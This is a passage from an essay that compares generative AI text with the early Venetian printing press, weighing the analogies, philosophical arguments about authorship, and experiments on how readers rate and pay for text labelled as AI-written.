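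Dondi's evidence includes the ledger of Francesco de Madiis, a Venetian bookseller who recorded what he sold between 1484 and 1488. She concentrates on his cheapest and most popular stock, which included little psalters for children, and thinks printing made this trade possible. New writing also did well. Dondi counts 11,865 fifteenth-century editions of works written since 1450, almost as many as the 12,518 editions of medieval works and three times the number of editions of classical works.

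Some scholars gained as well. Dittmar and Seabold report that before printing the median professor at an Italian university earned no more than a skilled worker, and that professors' salaries rose sharply after presses reached Italy in the late 1460s and 1470s. Teachers of scientific subjects such as anatomy and astronomy received the largest rises. Dittmar and Seabold suggest that print changed how scholars made their reputations, so that universities had to bid for the famous ones. Italian universities were also changing in other ways, and Dondi's doubts about the data may apply here too, but the figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that cheap books lowered the value of learning.

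Zhao's findings partly confirm de Strata's account that printers were selling simple books to people without much education. De Strata thought this was bad, but Bussi was delighted that even a poor man could now own a library. In 1483 the friar Iacopo Filippo Foresti wrote a popular history of the world to give ordinary readers knowledge that only a few had enjoyed. Someone who counts the benefit to new readers will conclude that the press raised the value of writing, even though the price of a typical book fell and many books were of poor quality.

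That benefit may be smaller with generative AI. Many buyers of printed books had previously owned none or been unable to read, whereas nearly every adult in rich countries today can read and already has more to read than they have time for. AI-generated text could still reach people whom publishers neglect, such as speakers of minor languages or patients who need a medical leaflet in plainer words. For most other readers, it competes with what they already read.

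### How the book trade learned to sort

Perotti never got his papal inspector, but printers hired correctors, scholars who prepared the text and checked the proofs. Some authors insisted on correctors. In 1475 Petrus Negri, a Dominican who had just published a theological treatise, threatened Church court action against any printer who reprinted it inaccurately, without a competent corrector. A good corrector became a selling point. In 1474 the editor Giovanni Calfurnio wrote that the Roman printers had left hardly a sound word in one commentary, and praised the Venetian bookseller Antonio Moreto for keeping to the corrected text.

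Correctors did not guarantee reliable texts. According to Monfasani, Moreto put his own name on letters of praise addressed to other people. In 1506 the scholar Marino Becichemo gave him a book to reissue because the first edition was full of errors, but the new edition was too.

A printer who put his name in a book also gave buyers some protection, since they could avoid him next time. Governments liked the practice because it let them know whom to punish, and an English decree of 1637 required both the printer's name and the author's. Printers often left their names off to avoid punishment. *Contrastive Attention Networks for Attribution of Early Modern Print* (2023) reports that about a quarter of known books and pamphlets from the invention of the press to the eighteenth century don't name their printer. *Theatre Chapbooks At Scale* (2026) reports that the name is missing from 40,952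 of 78,524 volumes from seventeenth-century Spain and Portugal, more than half. Researchers identify unnamed printers by matching damaged letters in their books with the same letters in books that name the printer.

The privilege was a temporary monopoly. It affected quality indirectly, because a printer who would not face a pirated copy within weeks could afford to pay a better editor. In September 1469 Venice gave the German printer Johannes of Speyer the sole right to print there for five years. He died within months, the monopoly lapsed, and for more than two decades the government left the trade almost alone. From 1492 it regularly granted printers exclusive rights to particular titles, at least 254 of them by 1526. Kostylo describes the system as a way of making books scarce again after competition had driven prices too low for many presses to survive.

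Official checking of texts came last and served several purposes. Venice appointed the scholar Andrea Navagero to revise books in 1515, and Kostylo says his job at first was mostly to ensure correct editions that would sell. Licensing elsewhere required printers to get permission before publishing, mainly to suppress heresy and sedition. John Milton attacked the English version in *Areopagitica* (1644), partly on practical grounds. He argued that a man learned enough to judge other people's books would find nothing more tedious than to be "the perpetual reader of unchosen books and pamphlets", so the job would go to someone ignorant or greedy.

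These arrangements took decades to develop. Printers had worked in Venice for 23 years before the city began to grant privileges regularly, and for 46 before it appointed Navagero. De Strata therefore judged the trade of his day fairly, though he predicted its future poorly.

### The textpocalypse and slop

Matthew Kirschenbaum, a historian of word processing, made a recent version of this forecast in "Prepare for the Textpocalypse", an essay in *The Atlantic* in March 2023. Because one program can prompt another, he argued, machines might go on producing text that nobody had asked for. He called this "gray goo, but for the written word", after the imagined disaster in which tiny self-copying machines consume the world. He compared it to spam but thought it could be worse, because people might have no reliable way to filter out text that reads as if a person wrote it. He feared that eventually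 nobody would be able to communicate dependably online.

Kirschenbaum was right about the quantity of AI-generated text. Reimers and Waldfogel estimate that more than half of Amazon's new ebooks contain some. But the worst outcome he described has not happened. People still write to colleagues and read the news online, perhaps because they mostly rely on senders and publications they already know.

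Low-quality AI-generated content is usually called "slop". The programmer Simon Willison helped to popularise the word in May 2024 by comparing it to "spam". Just as not all advertising is spam, he wrote, not all AI-generated content is slop. He used the word for content that somebody generates mindlessly and pushes on people who did not request it. Merriam-Webster made "slop" its word of the year for 2025 and defined it by low quality and quantity as well as by the use of AI. On Willison's definition the fault lies in the lack of care, which was also de Strata's view. De Strata objected to printers but does not seem to have thought that printed books were inherently unworthy of reading.

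*Clarkesworld*, an American science-fiction magazine that pays by the word and reads stories from anyone, met the problem early. In February 2023 its editor, Neil Clarke, received about 700 stories from people and 500 that he judged to be machine-written before he closed submissions on the 20th. Clarke blamed people who had heard online that ChatGPT was an easy way to earn money. The machine-written stories were bad and he rejected them, so the magazine's readers were no worse off. But a story generated in seconds still took an editor time to reject, which delayed the writers waiting in the same queue.

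The book market could also suffer from a problem that the economist George Akerlof described in 1970, using second-hand cars. Buyers who cannot tell a good car from a bad one will offer only an average price. Owners of good cars then keep them, average quality falls, and buyers offer even less. If readers cannot tell careful books from careless ones before they pay, they may refuse to pay for careful ones, and the people who write them may give up. The argument is strongest for books by unknown authors on subjects where readers cannot spot mistakes, such as a guide to edible mushrooms. It is weaker for novels, since anyone can read the first chapter free, and weakest for authors whose work the reader already knows. Sales data are needed to show whether earnings have fallen, because complaints were just as loud in 1473.

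### Caps, moderators and what is still missing

Amazon is one of two large distributors that have responded by limiting how much each person may submit. In September 2023 it lowered the number of new titles that one account could publish through its self-publishing service to three a day. That still allows more than a thousand books a year, compared with the 593 editions that all the presses of Venice had produced by 1480. The cap probably stops the crudest automated uploading, but it makes little difference to someone who publishes a poor book every week.

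The preprint server arXiv, where scientists post papers without waiting for a journal, has gone much further. In late 2025 it stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers in computer science unless a journal or conference had reviewed them. On 1 October 2026 it limited each submitter to two papers a month. Its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, calls the cap a stopgap. Monthly submissions had roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September, and moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope". *Times Higher Education* reported in November that submissions reached a record 42,152 in October. The total might have been higher without the limit, but the cap does not restrict the number of submitters, and it applies regardless of the quality of their papers.

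Other checks are more like the corrector's. Since August 2025 administrators of the English Wikipedia have been able to delete an article immediately if it shows signs that nobody reviewed a model's output, such as references that do not exist. The rule does not apply to editors who use a model and check the result. Traditional publishers and magazine editors still read what they accept. Since March 2024 Google has told website owners that it will demote pages produced in bulk to manipulate its rankings, whether a person or a machine wrote them.

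Self-published books mostly lack equivalents of the printer's name and the privilege. Amazon does not show buyers what publishers tell it about their use of AI. Authors' groups offer human-authored labels, but these can at best show who wrote a book, not whether anyone checked it. Because American copyright does not cover a model's own wording, a publisher also has less reason to spend money improving that wording than a Venetian printer with a privilege had to improve a text.

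In fifteenth-century Venice, bankruptcy ruined good printers along with bad ones, but it also meant that no printer could go on for long publishing books that hardly anyone bought. A person who uploads a hundred AI-generated ebooks risks almost nothing and can profit from a few mistaken purchases, so the market will not remove the books by itself. Someone else has to do the sorting, and the easiest way is to trust familiar names. In 2023 Clarke could have protected himself by charging a fee or accepting stories only from established writers, but he thought such barriers would shut out beginners and writers in poorer countries, and he reopened submissions to everyone the month after he closed them.

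## Does the comparison hold when the machine composes the words?

The printers who flooded Venice with faulty editions of the classics had not written any of them. Because the press only copied texts, scribes had good reason to fear it but poets had little. Someone could therefore accept everything historians have found about early printing and still deny that much of it applies to a machine that writes.

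The historian Yuval Noah Harari puts this objection simply in *Artificial Intelligence*. Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible, he writes, but it could not write a commentary on the Bible or compose a new holy book, and AI can do both. According to Mind Matters (2026), which disagrees with him, he has also said that AI will soon take over "anything made of words". Harari concludes that AI is an agent and not a tool. Margaryan (2025) disagrees in *AI is not an agent*, and thinks AI is a tool like any other. The objection doesn't depend on who is right, because even if a language model is only a tool, it supplies the wording, which the press never did.

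### Three machines compared

People who compare AI with the press often don't say which property of the press they have in mind. Qadri, Prabhakaran and Denton (2026), in *AI is (not) the new*, warn that such loose comparisons lead governments to regulate the wrong thing. They distinguish a technology's structural consequences, which follow from how it works, from contingent ones, which depend on what people do with it. The spread of identical copies was a structural consequence of the press, while the split in the Catholic Church was contingent because it also required vernacular translators and princes willing to protect them.

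Much of what people hope or fear from the history of printing depended on human choices. Venice chose to grant privileges, and printers chose to hire correctors. Nothing about a language model guarantees that anyone will do the equivalent. The press itself tended to make texts uniform, whereas a language model can produce a different text each time it receives the same request.

| | Printing press | Camera | Language model |
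|---|---|---|---|
| What does it make? | Identical copies of a finished text | A picture of the scene in front of the lens | New text to fit a request |
| Who chooses the content? | The author, though the printer decides what to issue | The photographer chooses the scene, which supplies the detail | The user chooses the subject, and the model supplies most of the wording |
| What work is left to the person? | All the writing, editing and correcting | Finding or arranging the subject, framing, timing | Asking, selecting, checking, and as much rewriting as the user cares to do |
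| Can a buyer see the difference? | Yes, print rarely passes for handwriting | Usually | Often not, because both are just words |

The printing press and the language model have little in common except that both make text cheap to produce. The bankruptcies in Venice and readers' preference for a bad Ovid happened because text became cheap and quick to produce, regardless of who composed it, so they are still useful evidence about a glut. The press is much weaker evidence about what will happen to authors. Scribes are a better precedent for them, because scribes lost work to a machine, although few people had valued them for originality.

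The camera is a closer match, because it took over decisions that painters used to make. But buyers could see that a photograph was not a painting, and the artist John Menick points out that taste had to change a great deal before a daguerreotype could replace a colourful miniature. He also cites the Dutch scholar Hans Rooseboom, who found that miniature painting was declining in the Netherlands, and perhaps in England, before photography arrived. A publisher who replaces a human writer with a model does not have to wait for taste to change, because readers may not notice. AI-generated text could therefore displace human writing faster than photographs displaced miniatures, even if nobody prefers it.

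### Language models as a cultural technology

The strongest defence of the comparison with print comes from four academics, among them the psychologist Alison Gopnik, who first proposed it. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science*, Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025) argue that people should class models with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, not with intelligent agents. Another of the four, Cosma Shalizi (2025), explains what makes a technology cultural in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. People hand down every technology from one generation to the next, but writing, printing and sound recording also change how people hand things down. He thinks language models do too, because they let a user draw on what millions of strangers have written. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is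 dealing, through the program, with the people who wrote thousands of earlier letters.

Shalizi mocks people who worry about superintelligence, saying they might as well have nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. The joke has dated badly now that companies run models as agents that carry out long tasks on their own. But his point about where a model's words come from does not depend on the joke, and it weakens Harari's contrast, since a model can compose a sermon only because people wrote sermons before.

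Generative AI also resembles print in a way that Harari leaves out. Farrell and colleagues say that every new cultural technology creates conflict between the people who produce information and those who distribute it. Distributors want to get the producers' work cheaply, while producers want cheap distribution. Farrell and colleagues expect the conflict to be worse this time, because a few companies own the models and can process nearly everything at once.

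Unlike a catalogue card, which sends the reader to a book with an author, a model blends its sources before it produces a sentence, so the reader gets an answer with no origin attached. Qadri and colleagues consider this loss of provenance structural and think that adding citations afterwards repairs only part of it. Farrell and Shalizi are more hopeful. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology*, they write that someone with the right access to a model and its training texts can trace an output back to particular authors. These claims are compatible because ordinary readers do not have that access, so the job applicant never learns whose letters the model drew on.

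In *Three Types of Art Technologies*, Hertzmann, who has done most to promote the comparison with photography, sorts tools by what they take over from the artist. Tools of direct control, such as the word processor, remove drudgery but leave the artist to make much the same decisions. Distribution technologies, such as movable type and recorded music, bring existing work to more people. Decision-making technologies, such as photography and image generators, decide the small details automatically and leave the user with broad controls. He says most technologies do more than one of these things.

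By this classification, a model that writes a story from a prompt presumably belongs with the camera, not the press. But Hertzmann adds that when language models reproduce information they have memorised, they can be seen as a way of transferring it, like a database or search engine. This may explain some of the disagreement. A student who asks a chatbot what Aristotle thought about friendship is using it roughly as a library. If she then asks it to write her essay on friendship, the press is no longer a very useful comparison. Hertzmann thinks distribution technologies also change art. Recording began as a way to hear musicians who were not in the room, and it eventually led to hip-hop, which DJs first made by manipulating records on turntables.

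### Goodman on originals and copies

The philosopher Nelson Goodman offered a way to explain why a text can conceal its origin better than a picture can. In *Languages of Art* (1968) he called an art autographic if "even the most exact duplication of it does not thereby count as genuine". Painting is autographic. Only the canvas that Raphael painted in 1505 is his *Madonna del Granduca*, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Goodman's Aesthetics* (2005) explains. An autographic work need not be unique. Rembrandt could print many impressions of an etched self-portrait, but a print is genuine only if it came from his plate.

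Literature is allographic, which means that any correct copy is the work itself. A cheap paperback of *Don Quixote* with every word and comma in place is as much *Don Quixote* as the first edition. Goodman's distinction also helps explain why a printed Cicero could replace a plain handwritten one, while a printed copy of the prayers in an illuminated book of hours could not replace the original, which was partly a painting.

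In a story by Jorge Luis Borges, a French writer named Pierre Menard sets out to compose, without copying, pages that match *Don Quixote* word for word. The narrator finds them far richer than Cervantes's. Goodman held that Menard had merely produced another copy of the same text, though he might have suggested a new way to read it. By the same reasoning, if a poet and a language model each came up with the same haiku, there would be one haiku, and nobody could tell from its words which of them had produced a given copy. A buyer who doubts a Rembrandt print, by contrast, can have somebody examine the paper and ink.

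Goodman was explaining what makes two copies the same work, which he kept separate from what makes a work good or interesting. A reader can agree with him that two texts are identical and still want to know where each came from. He also based his categories on what people in each art actually do, and thought an art's category could change. Music, on his account, had an autographic stage before it had a notation, and architecture was still "a mixed and transitional case". *Are digital images allographic?* (D'Cruz and Magnus, 2014) defends the distinction against the claim that digital images, which anyone can copy exactly, destroy it. If readers began to insist on human-authored labels, they would be treating literature as partly autographic, since a copy would then need the right history as well as the right words.

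The American critic Arthur Danto thought history mattered more than Goodman allowed. Gal, in *Is Generative AI in Aesthetics Really New?*, describes Danto's view that two things can look exactly alike and still be different works because their makers meant different things. Andy Warhol's *Brillo Boxes* of 1964, for example, looked like the cartons in a supermarket. Roy Lichtenstein copied a diagram of a Cézanne portrait from a book by Erle Loran, who accused him of plagiarism, but Danto considered the painting an original because of what Lichtenstein intended by it. Gal infers that Danto would have accepted AI-generated images with a clear intention behind them. By the same reasoning, a haiku that a program produced overnight without anyone meaning it would not be the poet's haiku, even if every letter matched.

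### Dutton's sped-up pianist

The fullest argument that origins matter comes from the philosopher Denis Dutton's 1979 paper on forgery, *Artistic Crimes*. Dutton imagines a man called Smith who is enthralled by a new recording of Liszt's *Transcendental Etudes*, especially by the pianist's speed and control. His friend Jones tells him that the pianist played at practice tempo and the engineers sped up the recording. Smith loses his enthusiasm, although the recording sounds the same. The writer Arthur Koestler held that an object's origin has nothing to do with its aesthetic merit, which would make Smith confused or a snob.

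Dutton defends Smith by arguing that every work of art is a kind of performance, because somebody made it by solving problems with limited means. People who listen to Schubert's "Erlkönig" hear a pleasing sound, but also how Schubert dealt with the three voices in Goethe's poem. Smith admired something he thought a person had done with ten fingers. On this account, a forgery is bad because it misrepresents an achievement. In 1937 a leading expert greeted *Christ and the Disciples at Emmaus* as Vermeer's masterpiece. After the Second World War, the Dutch painter Han van Meegeren confessed to painting it. The paint had not changed, but what experts had praised as a seventeenth-century triumph turned out to be a clever twentieth-century imitation.

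If a language model kept a novel's forty characters distinct, a reader who admires the novelist for it is in Smith's position. Dutton's argument supports telling readers that a machine did the work, but gives no reason to ban the machine. He said he would not oppose altering the tempo of recordings, and imagined listeners learning to praise the engineers for it. He also thought some mistakes about who made a work hardly matter. If Shelley turned out to have written certain decent stanzas credited to Keats, critics would not need to rethink them, since the achievement would be about the same.

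Replacing Keats with a language model is a bigger change. Dutton quotes the philosopher Kendall Walton, who remarked that making the Grand Canyon would hardly be an achievement for an all-powerful God, because it would be too easy. A sonnet that a model writes in two seconds may strike readers the same way. They might reasonably admire the engineers who built the model, but not for that particular sonnet.

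Dutton went further and claimed that concern with origins is part of the concept of art. This seems too strong for a lot of reading. Someone reading a thriller on a train wants to know who the murderer is, and may not think about the author's skill. Dutton distinguished enjoying a thing from admiring it, and his argument is about admiration. It should therefore apply most to writing that people praise as a feat, such as difficult verse, and much less to writing they read only for enjoyment.

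### Who answers for the words

Origin also matters when a text commits someone to what it says. In *Large Language Models Threaten Language’s Epistemic and Communicative Foundations*, Srivastava (2025) worries that models can separate words from human thought and make it unclear who is accountable for them. Promises and testimony seem most at risk, because they are worth little unless a person takes responsibility for them.

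But that person need not have chosen the words. Couples who marry with vows that a church wrote centuries ago are as married as couples who write their own. Lawyers often draft a witness's statement, which a court can accept because the witness has signed it and can be questioned about it. A borrower who signs a loan agreement owes the money whether a solicitor or a chatbot drafted the terms. Srivastava's worry is justified when people send out text they have not read, but it is much weaker when someone checks the text and takes responsibility for it.

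*Authorship without writing* applies this idea to research papers. In large scientific teams, the senior author may guide a project and vouch for its integrity without writing any of the paper. The preprint argues that a researcher who uses a model can, under specific conditions, be an author in the same way, even if the model produced a complete draft. The comparison fits science fairly well because the findings matter more than the phrasing. But a senior author can ask a junior colleague who was in the laboratory what happened, whereas a researcher who is unsure about a model's sentence has to go back to the evidence herself.

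### Chiang's count of choices

Ted Chiang argues that a short prompt leaves too few choices for art. According to the artist Tim Boucher, Chiang estimates that a 10,000-word text takes about 10,000 choices. By that count, a person who types a hundred-word prompt for a story of that length has made about a hundred.

Photographers also don't choose most of the details in their pictures, but the leaves in a photograph of an oak come from the oak, while the details a model adds to a story come from patterns in what other people have written. Farrell and colleagues note that models tend to be most accurate in the situations most common in their training data and least accurate in rare or new ones. This may explain why Manovich found that image generators tended to return to familiar results.

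Boucher objects that he hardly chooses when his work is going well. This does little to weaken the argument, since a practised writer's instincts come from years of earlier choices and are still hers. The blog post *AI can't make art, only you can* argues more convincingly that the number of choices matters less than whether a person gives the work its meaning. Conceptual art supports this. The American artist Sol LeWitt wrote instructions for drawings that other people made, and Hertzmann, in *A Catalog of “AI” Art Analogies*, likens this to giving instructions to software. He adds that conceptual art is a small part of the art people care about, and that skill and effort count for more in the rest. Long novels belong with the rest, since few people would read one for its idea alone.

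The count also depends on how someone works. The Italian philosopher Luciano Floridi calls the practice of creating new works with a language model "distant writing". *Agency and Epistemic Integrity in Distant Writing* (Rodrigues, 2025) examines this practice. Someone who works this way for a year may reject hundreds of drafts, reorder the chapters and rewrite the ending many times. Chiang's argument is convincing for a single prompt but gets weaker with every revision.

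Oliver (2024), in *Why Ted Chiang was wrong*, agreed that AI was writing poor poetry at the time but disagreed that the technology makes good art impossible. Chiang's count of choices doesn't depend on the quality of the result. A better model makes it easier to get a good story from a short prompt, so the user may make even fewer choices than before.

### Recordings, ghostwriters and workshops

Hertzmann warns that people may choose an analogy to suit their agenda. Comparing AI with photography suggests that critics will eventually accept AI, but it plays down the harm to people's careers and leaves out where the training data came from. Other precedents may fit the writing of books better.

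The comparison with recorded music is useful mainly as labour history. In the 1920s and 1930s, American musicians' unions advertised against "robots" that were taking over live performance. The unions could not stop recording, but Hertzmann says they won some protections for their members. Recorded music is no better than the press as a model of machine composition, because a record plays what musicians have already performed.

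Ghostwriting is a closer comparison, because buyers cannot detect it by reading the book. Readers who accept it in celebrity memoirs would probably mind it in a collection of poems, which suggests that their acceptance of AI-generated text will also depend on the genre. But a ghostwriter charges for months of work, so most people cannot afford one. A language model costs its users very little and can write a thousand books in the time a ghostwriter needs for one.

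In a 1950s Roald Dahl story, retold in The MIT Press Reader's *What Is Authorship When Machines Can Write?*, an engineer and failed writer named Adolph Knipe builds a machine that turns out mediocre fiction, which he sells for less than human authors can. He then offers the authors a contract that pays them to stop writing and let him use their names. He is buying their reputations, which his machine cannot produce.

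The painter's workshop may be the best comparison for a novelist who plans her book carefully and has a model draft parts of it. A master designed the picture, assistants painted much of it, and he corrected the result and sold it as his own. Uebel and Hamamra (2026) argue in *Authorship After Generative AI* that the solitary author was always something of a myth, because creative work has always relied on archives and other people's labour. Workshops are good evidence for this, but they also show that buyers could accept shared work and still care who had done which part. In 1618 Peter Paul Rubens offered pictures to the English diplomat Dudley Carleton in exchange for a collection of ancient marbles. Rubens listed which ones he had painted himself and which his pupils had begun and he had retouched. Carleton preferred the ones Rubens had painted himself.

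Rubens had trained his assistants to paint in his manner, but a novelist who uses a commercial model gets the same habits of style as its other users. Carleton also had reason to believe the list, because Rubens was famous and had a reputation to lose. An unknown author who uploads a novel under a pen name has little reputation to lose if she misstates her share of the work.

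## Do readers value the human author or only the text?

Carleton may have preferred the pictures Rubens painted himself because he admired Rubens, or because they were better pictures. Nobody could have separated the two reasons in 1618, since no two of the paintings were the same. With text, a researcher can easily separate them by giving everybody the same story and telling half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that a language model did. Any difference in their reactions must come from the label.

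Psychologists use the term "AI disclosure penalty" for the drop in ratings when a text is labeled as AI-written. Most experiments have found this penalty, but it is usually small and has been hard to detect when readers had to give something up for the text.

### Ratings of the same text

*The Artificial Intelligence Disclosure Penalty*, published in the *Journal of Experimental Psychology: General*, reports the largest set of experiments. Raj, Berg and Seamans, three American business school professors, ran 16 of them between March 2023 and June 2024, with 27,491 people. Each participant rated a short poem or piece of prose, nearly always one that ChatGPT had produced. Some were told that an AI model had written it, and others that it was by a poet or, more often, by a participant in an earlier study. Ratings were 6.2 percent lower on average when the text was attributed to AI, according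 to Michigan Ross' *Readers Less Favorable Toward AI-Generated Creative Writing, Berg Research Finds*.

The three professors tried to eliminate the penalty by switching stories from the third person to the first, replacing human characters with animals, aliens or robots, giving the AI a name and a face, and having people read an article about how well AI handles emotion. Some of these changes occasionally seemed to make a difference, but none did so reliably.

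The last experiment replaced ChatGPT's samples with five stories that had won a *Writer's Digest* competition between 2018 and 2022. The AI label lowered the stories' appeal by 0.393 points, and a label crediting a person who had used an AI model lowered it by 0.390. The second label did not say how much the model had done, so readers may have assumed it wrote most of the story. Still, an author who admitted having a model draft two scenes would apparently lose about as much appeal as one who admitted having it write the whole book. This may be why most of the AI users in BookBub's survey did not disclose their use.

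Raj and his colleagues think readers penalize writing labeled as AI-generated because it seems less authentic. In every experiment where they asked how authentic the writing seemed, the label's effect on ratings disappeared once they controlled for the answer. This suggests they are right but doesn't prove it, because people rated the writing and judged its authenticity within a few minutes of each other, and someone who has decided to dislike a story may well call it inauthentic too.

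*Know Your Author* (Todasco and Cesare, 2026), a smaller experiment, seems at first to contradict them. Todasco and Cesare had Anthropic's Claude write two summer stories of about 200 words. They told some readers that the author was "J. Taylor, an American short fiction writer", told others that it was Claude, and named no author to the rest. The 254 people in the final sample gave average ratings on a seven-point scale of 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label. None of these differences was statistically significant.

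But the gap between 4.72 and 4.52 is about 4 percent, not far from the 6.2 percent in the larger set of experiments. Todasco and Cesare say they had enough readers to detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. The two results are therefore compatible, and the larger sample deserves more weight. It is harder to explain why the story with no author did worst. This may be chance, or readers may like having any author to think about.

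Of the 300 people Todasco and Cesare recruited, 43 could not say afterwards who they had been told wrote the story, though the attribution appeared directly above it. Many more readers would probably miss a small note on a bookseller's website. Readers who felt positive about AI were much more willing to recommend the story when it carried Claude's name, while readers who disliked AI preferred it under J. Taylor's. Opposite reactions like these can cancel out and produce an average penalty near zero.

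### What people pay

Rating a story is free, so a reader who believes in supporting human writers can express that belief by giving the AI story a 4 instead of a 5, without changing what she buys. Economists therefore prefer bids with real consequences, and they often use a procedure that Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published in 1964. Karim (2026), in *Artificial Aesthetics*, describes a version with a $15 budget. The participant names the most she would pay for an item, and a computer then draws a random price between $0 and $15. If her bid is at least as high as the price, she gets the item and pays the price drawn, not her bid. Otherwise she keeps her money.

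Suppose a story is worth $6 to a reader. If she bids $6 and the computer draws a price of $4, she buys the story and is $2 better off. If it draws $9, she buys nothing and loses nothing. Now suppose she bids $10 to show her support for writers. At a price of $9 she has to buy, and she pays $3 more than the story is worth to her. If she instead bids $3 in the hope of a bargain, then at a price of $4 she misses a story she would gladly have bought. Averaged over every possible price, she gains $1.20 by bidding $6, 67 cents by bidding $10 and 90 cents by bidding $3. She does best by bidding what the story is worth to her, so her bid is a good measure of that value.

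Bids are reliable only if bidders really have to pay. Karim explained the rules to 117 people and collected their bids for access to AI models, but never carried out the payments. People did not bid significantly more for text they found more beautiful, but this is weak evidence about what they would spend, because bids they never have to pay are little better than ratings.

Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, asked readers to give up real money or time to finish a story. In December 2024 they recruited 654 Americans and showed them all a short biography of the author Jason Brown, followed by a story about a professor struggling with the rise of AI. GPT-4 had written the story in Brown's manner. Half the readers were told this, and the other half believed that Brown had written it. The story stopped halfway, and Abel and Johnson asked how much of a 50-cent bonus each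 reader would give up to see the ending, and how many minutes, up to six, they would spend copying out text for it. A random draw then decided which of the two bids counted and how much money or time the ending would require.

Readers who knew of GPT-4's role rated the story 0.28 standard deviations lower on an index of quality (a standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary). They marked it down most for authenticity, atmosphere and literary merit. But they bid almost the same as other readers. The average bid was about 18 cents, and the two groups differed by 0.2 cents in money, 0.04 minutes in work and about 2 percent in reading time.

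The gap between opinion and payment was widest among the roughly 37 percent of readers who told Abel and Johnson that they would pay more for human writing, mostly because they found it more meaningful or worried about writers' livelihoods. These readers rated the AI-labelled story half a standard deviation lower than the one they thought was Brown's, but their bids did not differ significantly either.

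One explanation is that people overstate their principles when no money is at stake. Another is that the ratings and the bids measured different things. Readers rated the story's craft, but they bid to read the end of a story they had already half finished, and a person can want to know what happens without admiring whoever made it up. The second explanation fits Dutton's distinction between enjoying a work and admiring it. It also suggests that the bids might have differed if readers had been deciding whether to start the story, a possibility that Abel and Johnson raise. They add that people bid in private, whereas others can learn something about a buyer from a book on their shelf or a recommendation to a friend.

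The experiment could also have missed a small premium. Readers who rated the story one standard deviation higher bid 4.8 cents more, so a fall of 0.28 standard deviations in rated quality should have lowered bids by about 1.3 cents, or 7 percent. Abel and Johnson's sample of 654 people was big enough to rule out a large effect of the label, but not one that small.

In one of their 16 experiments, Raj and his colleagues similarly offered people the chance to give up a ten-cent bonus to read another sample. The label made no significant difference either. But in that experiment the label also didn't clearly lower ratings unless the researchers gave the AI a human name and picture, so the result adds only a little evidence.

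### The effort heuristic

People often judge how good something is by how much work they think went into it, which psychologists call the effort heuristic. Justin Kruger and colleagues demonstrated it in 2004 by giving readers the same poem and telling some that it had taken the poet four hours and others that it had taken eighteen. The readers who were told eighteen hours rated it higher.

An AI label should trigger this strongly. Todasco and Cesare asked readers to estimate how long the author had spent writing and refining the story. The typical estimate was 148 minutes when the story was credited to J. Taylor, 75 minutes when no author was named and 6 minutes when it was credited to Claude. Readers who thought the story took more work also enjoyed it more, even when they knew Claude had written it.

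Apparent lack of effort may not be why AI-generated text loses value. A reader who enjoys a story may assume that it took a long time to write, so the enjoyment could come first. The AI label also cut readers' estimates of the writing time by more than 95 percent but barely changed their ratings. If readers simply rewarded effort, the ratings should have fallen much further. Perhaps they expect a program to be quick and don't hold it against the story, just as nobody thinks less of a photograph because the shutter was open for a hundredth of a second.

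In their Open Forum article *Of art and artifice*, the Canadian academics Nathan Murray and Elisa Tersigni say they think effort will matter more as machines improve. They start from the economist Thorstein Veblen, who in 1899 compared a hand-wrought silver spoon with a machine-made copy in base metal. Veblen thought people preferred the silver spoon mainly because it was expensive and showed that they were rich. Murray and Tersigni reply that people also value the labour and skill in it, and they expect human writing to become something like a handmade good. They may be right about spoons, whose owners can usually see the hammer marks. But a novel's owner has to trust that a person put in the effort, and the bids in Abel and Johnson's experiment suggest that being told about it isn't enough to make people pay noticeably more.

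### Human work beside AI work

The most encouraging result for human makers concerns pictures. C. Blaine Horton, Michael White and Sheena Iyengar of Columbia Business School ran six experiments with about 3,000 people, using images that most viewers could not identify as human or AI work. In one exercise, people valued a picture 62 percent less when it had an AI label, although nobody was paying real money.

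They also found a contrast effect. In one experiment, 709 Americans each looked at two pictures, the second always labeled as made by a person. People judged the second picture more creative when the first was labeled as AI-made than when it was also labeled as human-made. Without AI work for comparison, a human label had little effect. Horton advises artists to remind customers how much of what they see online comes from an algorithm.

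Nobody seems to have repeated this test on prose or poetry. The nearest evidence is an MIT experiment in which people rated advertisements and campaign messages on subjects such as racism and exercise. MIT IDE (2023) reports that content written by ChatGPT alone got the highest average satisfaction. According to MIT Sloan, people who knew the source viewed human writing more favorably but did not think worse of the AI's work. This looks like a bonus for human authors rather than a penalty for machines. But the experiment does not show that the bonus comes from seeing human and AI work side by side, and short commercial copy from 2023 is very different from a novel.

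If the effect does hold for books, it will help human authors only where shoppers can see that the neighbouring books are AI-generated. Amazon does not show shoppers publishers' declarations of AI-generated content, so a human-written novel there does not appear beside books labelled as AI-generated.

### Letters, news and fiction

Readers do not treat every kind of text alike. The clearest comparison is *Understanding Reader Perception Shifts upon Disclosure of AI Authorship* (Nakano, Takezawa and colleagues, 2026), a Japanese study of 18 texts, ranging from an encyclopedia entry and a prose poem to a letter encouraging a friend in hospital. GPT-4o wrote all of them. Each of 261 people read four of the texts and rated the supposed author. They then read that AI had generated or edited a certain percentage of the text, with those sentences highlighted, and rated the author again.

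Readers generally thought less of the author after learning that AI was involved, rating the person as less trustworthy, caring, competent and likeable. The drop was steepest for social and personal writing, where readers complained about lost sincerity and a lack of effort. People who knew more about AI were more forgiving. These ratings concern the author, whereas the American experiments measured opinions of the text. The design also probably exaggerates the drop, because someone who has just judged a friend to be kind has reason to feel tricked on learning that a program wrote the kind words. But people often find out this way in real life.

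Labeling a news article as AI-generated may lower readers' trust in it without making it less persuasive. Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2025), in *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content but has limited broader effects*, gave 3,861 British adults an article about universal basic income that looked like a page from the BBC's website. The half who saw a note at the end saying that ChatGPT had generated it judged it less accurate, by 0.163 points on a five-point scale, and were less interested in learning about the policy. The note did not change their support for the policy. The participants came from a random sample of British addresses, so this finding is more representative than most of the others here.

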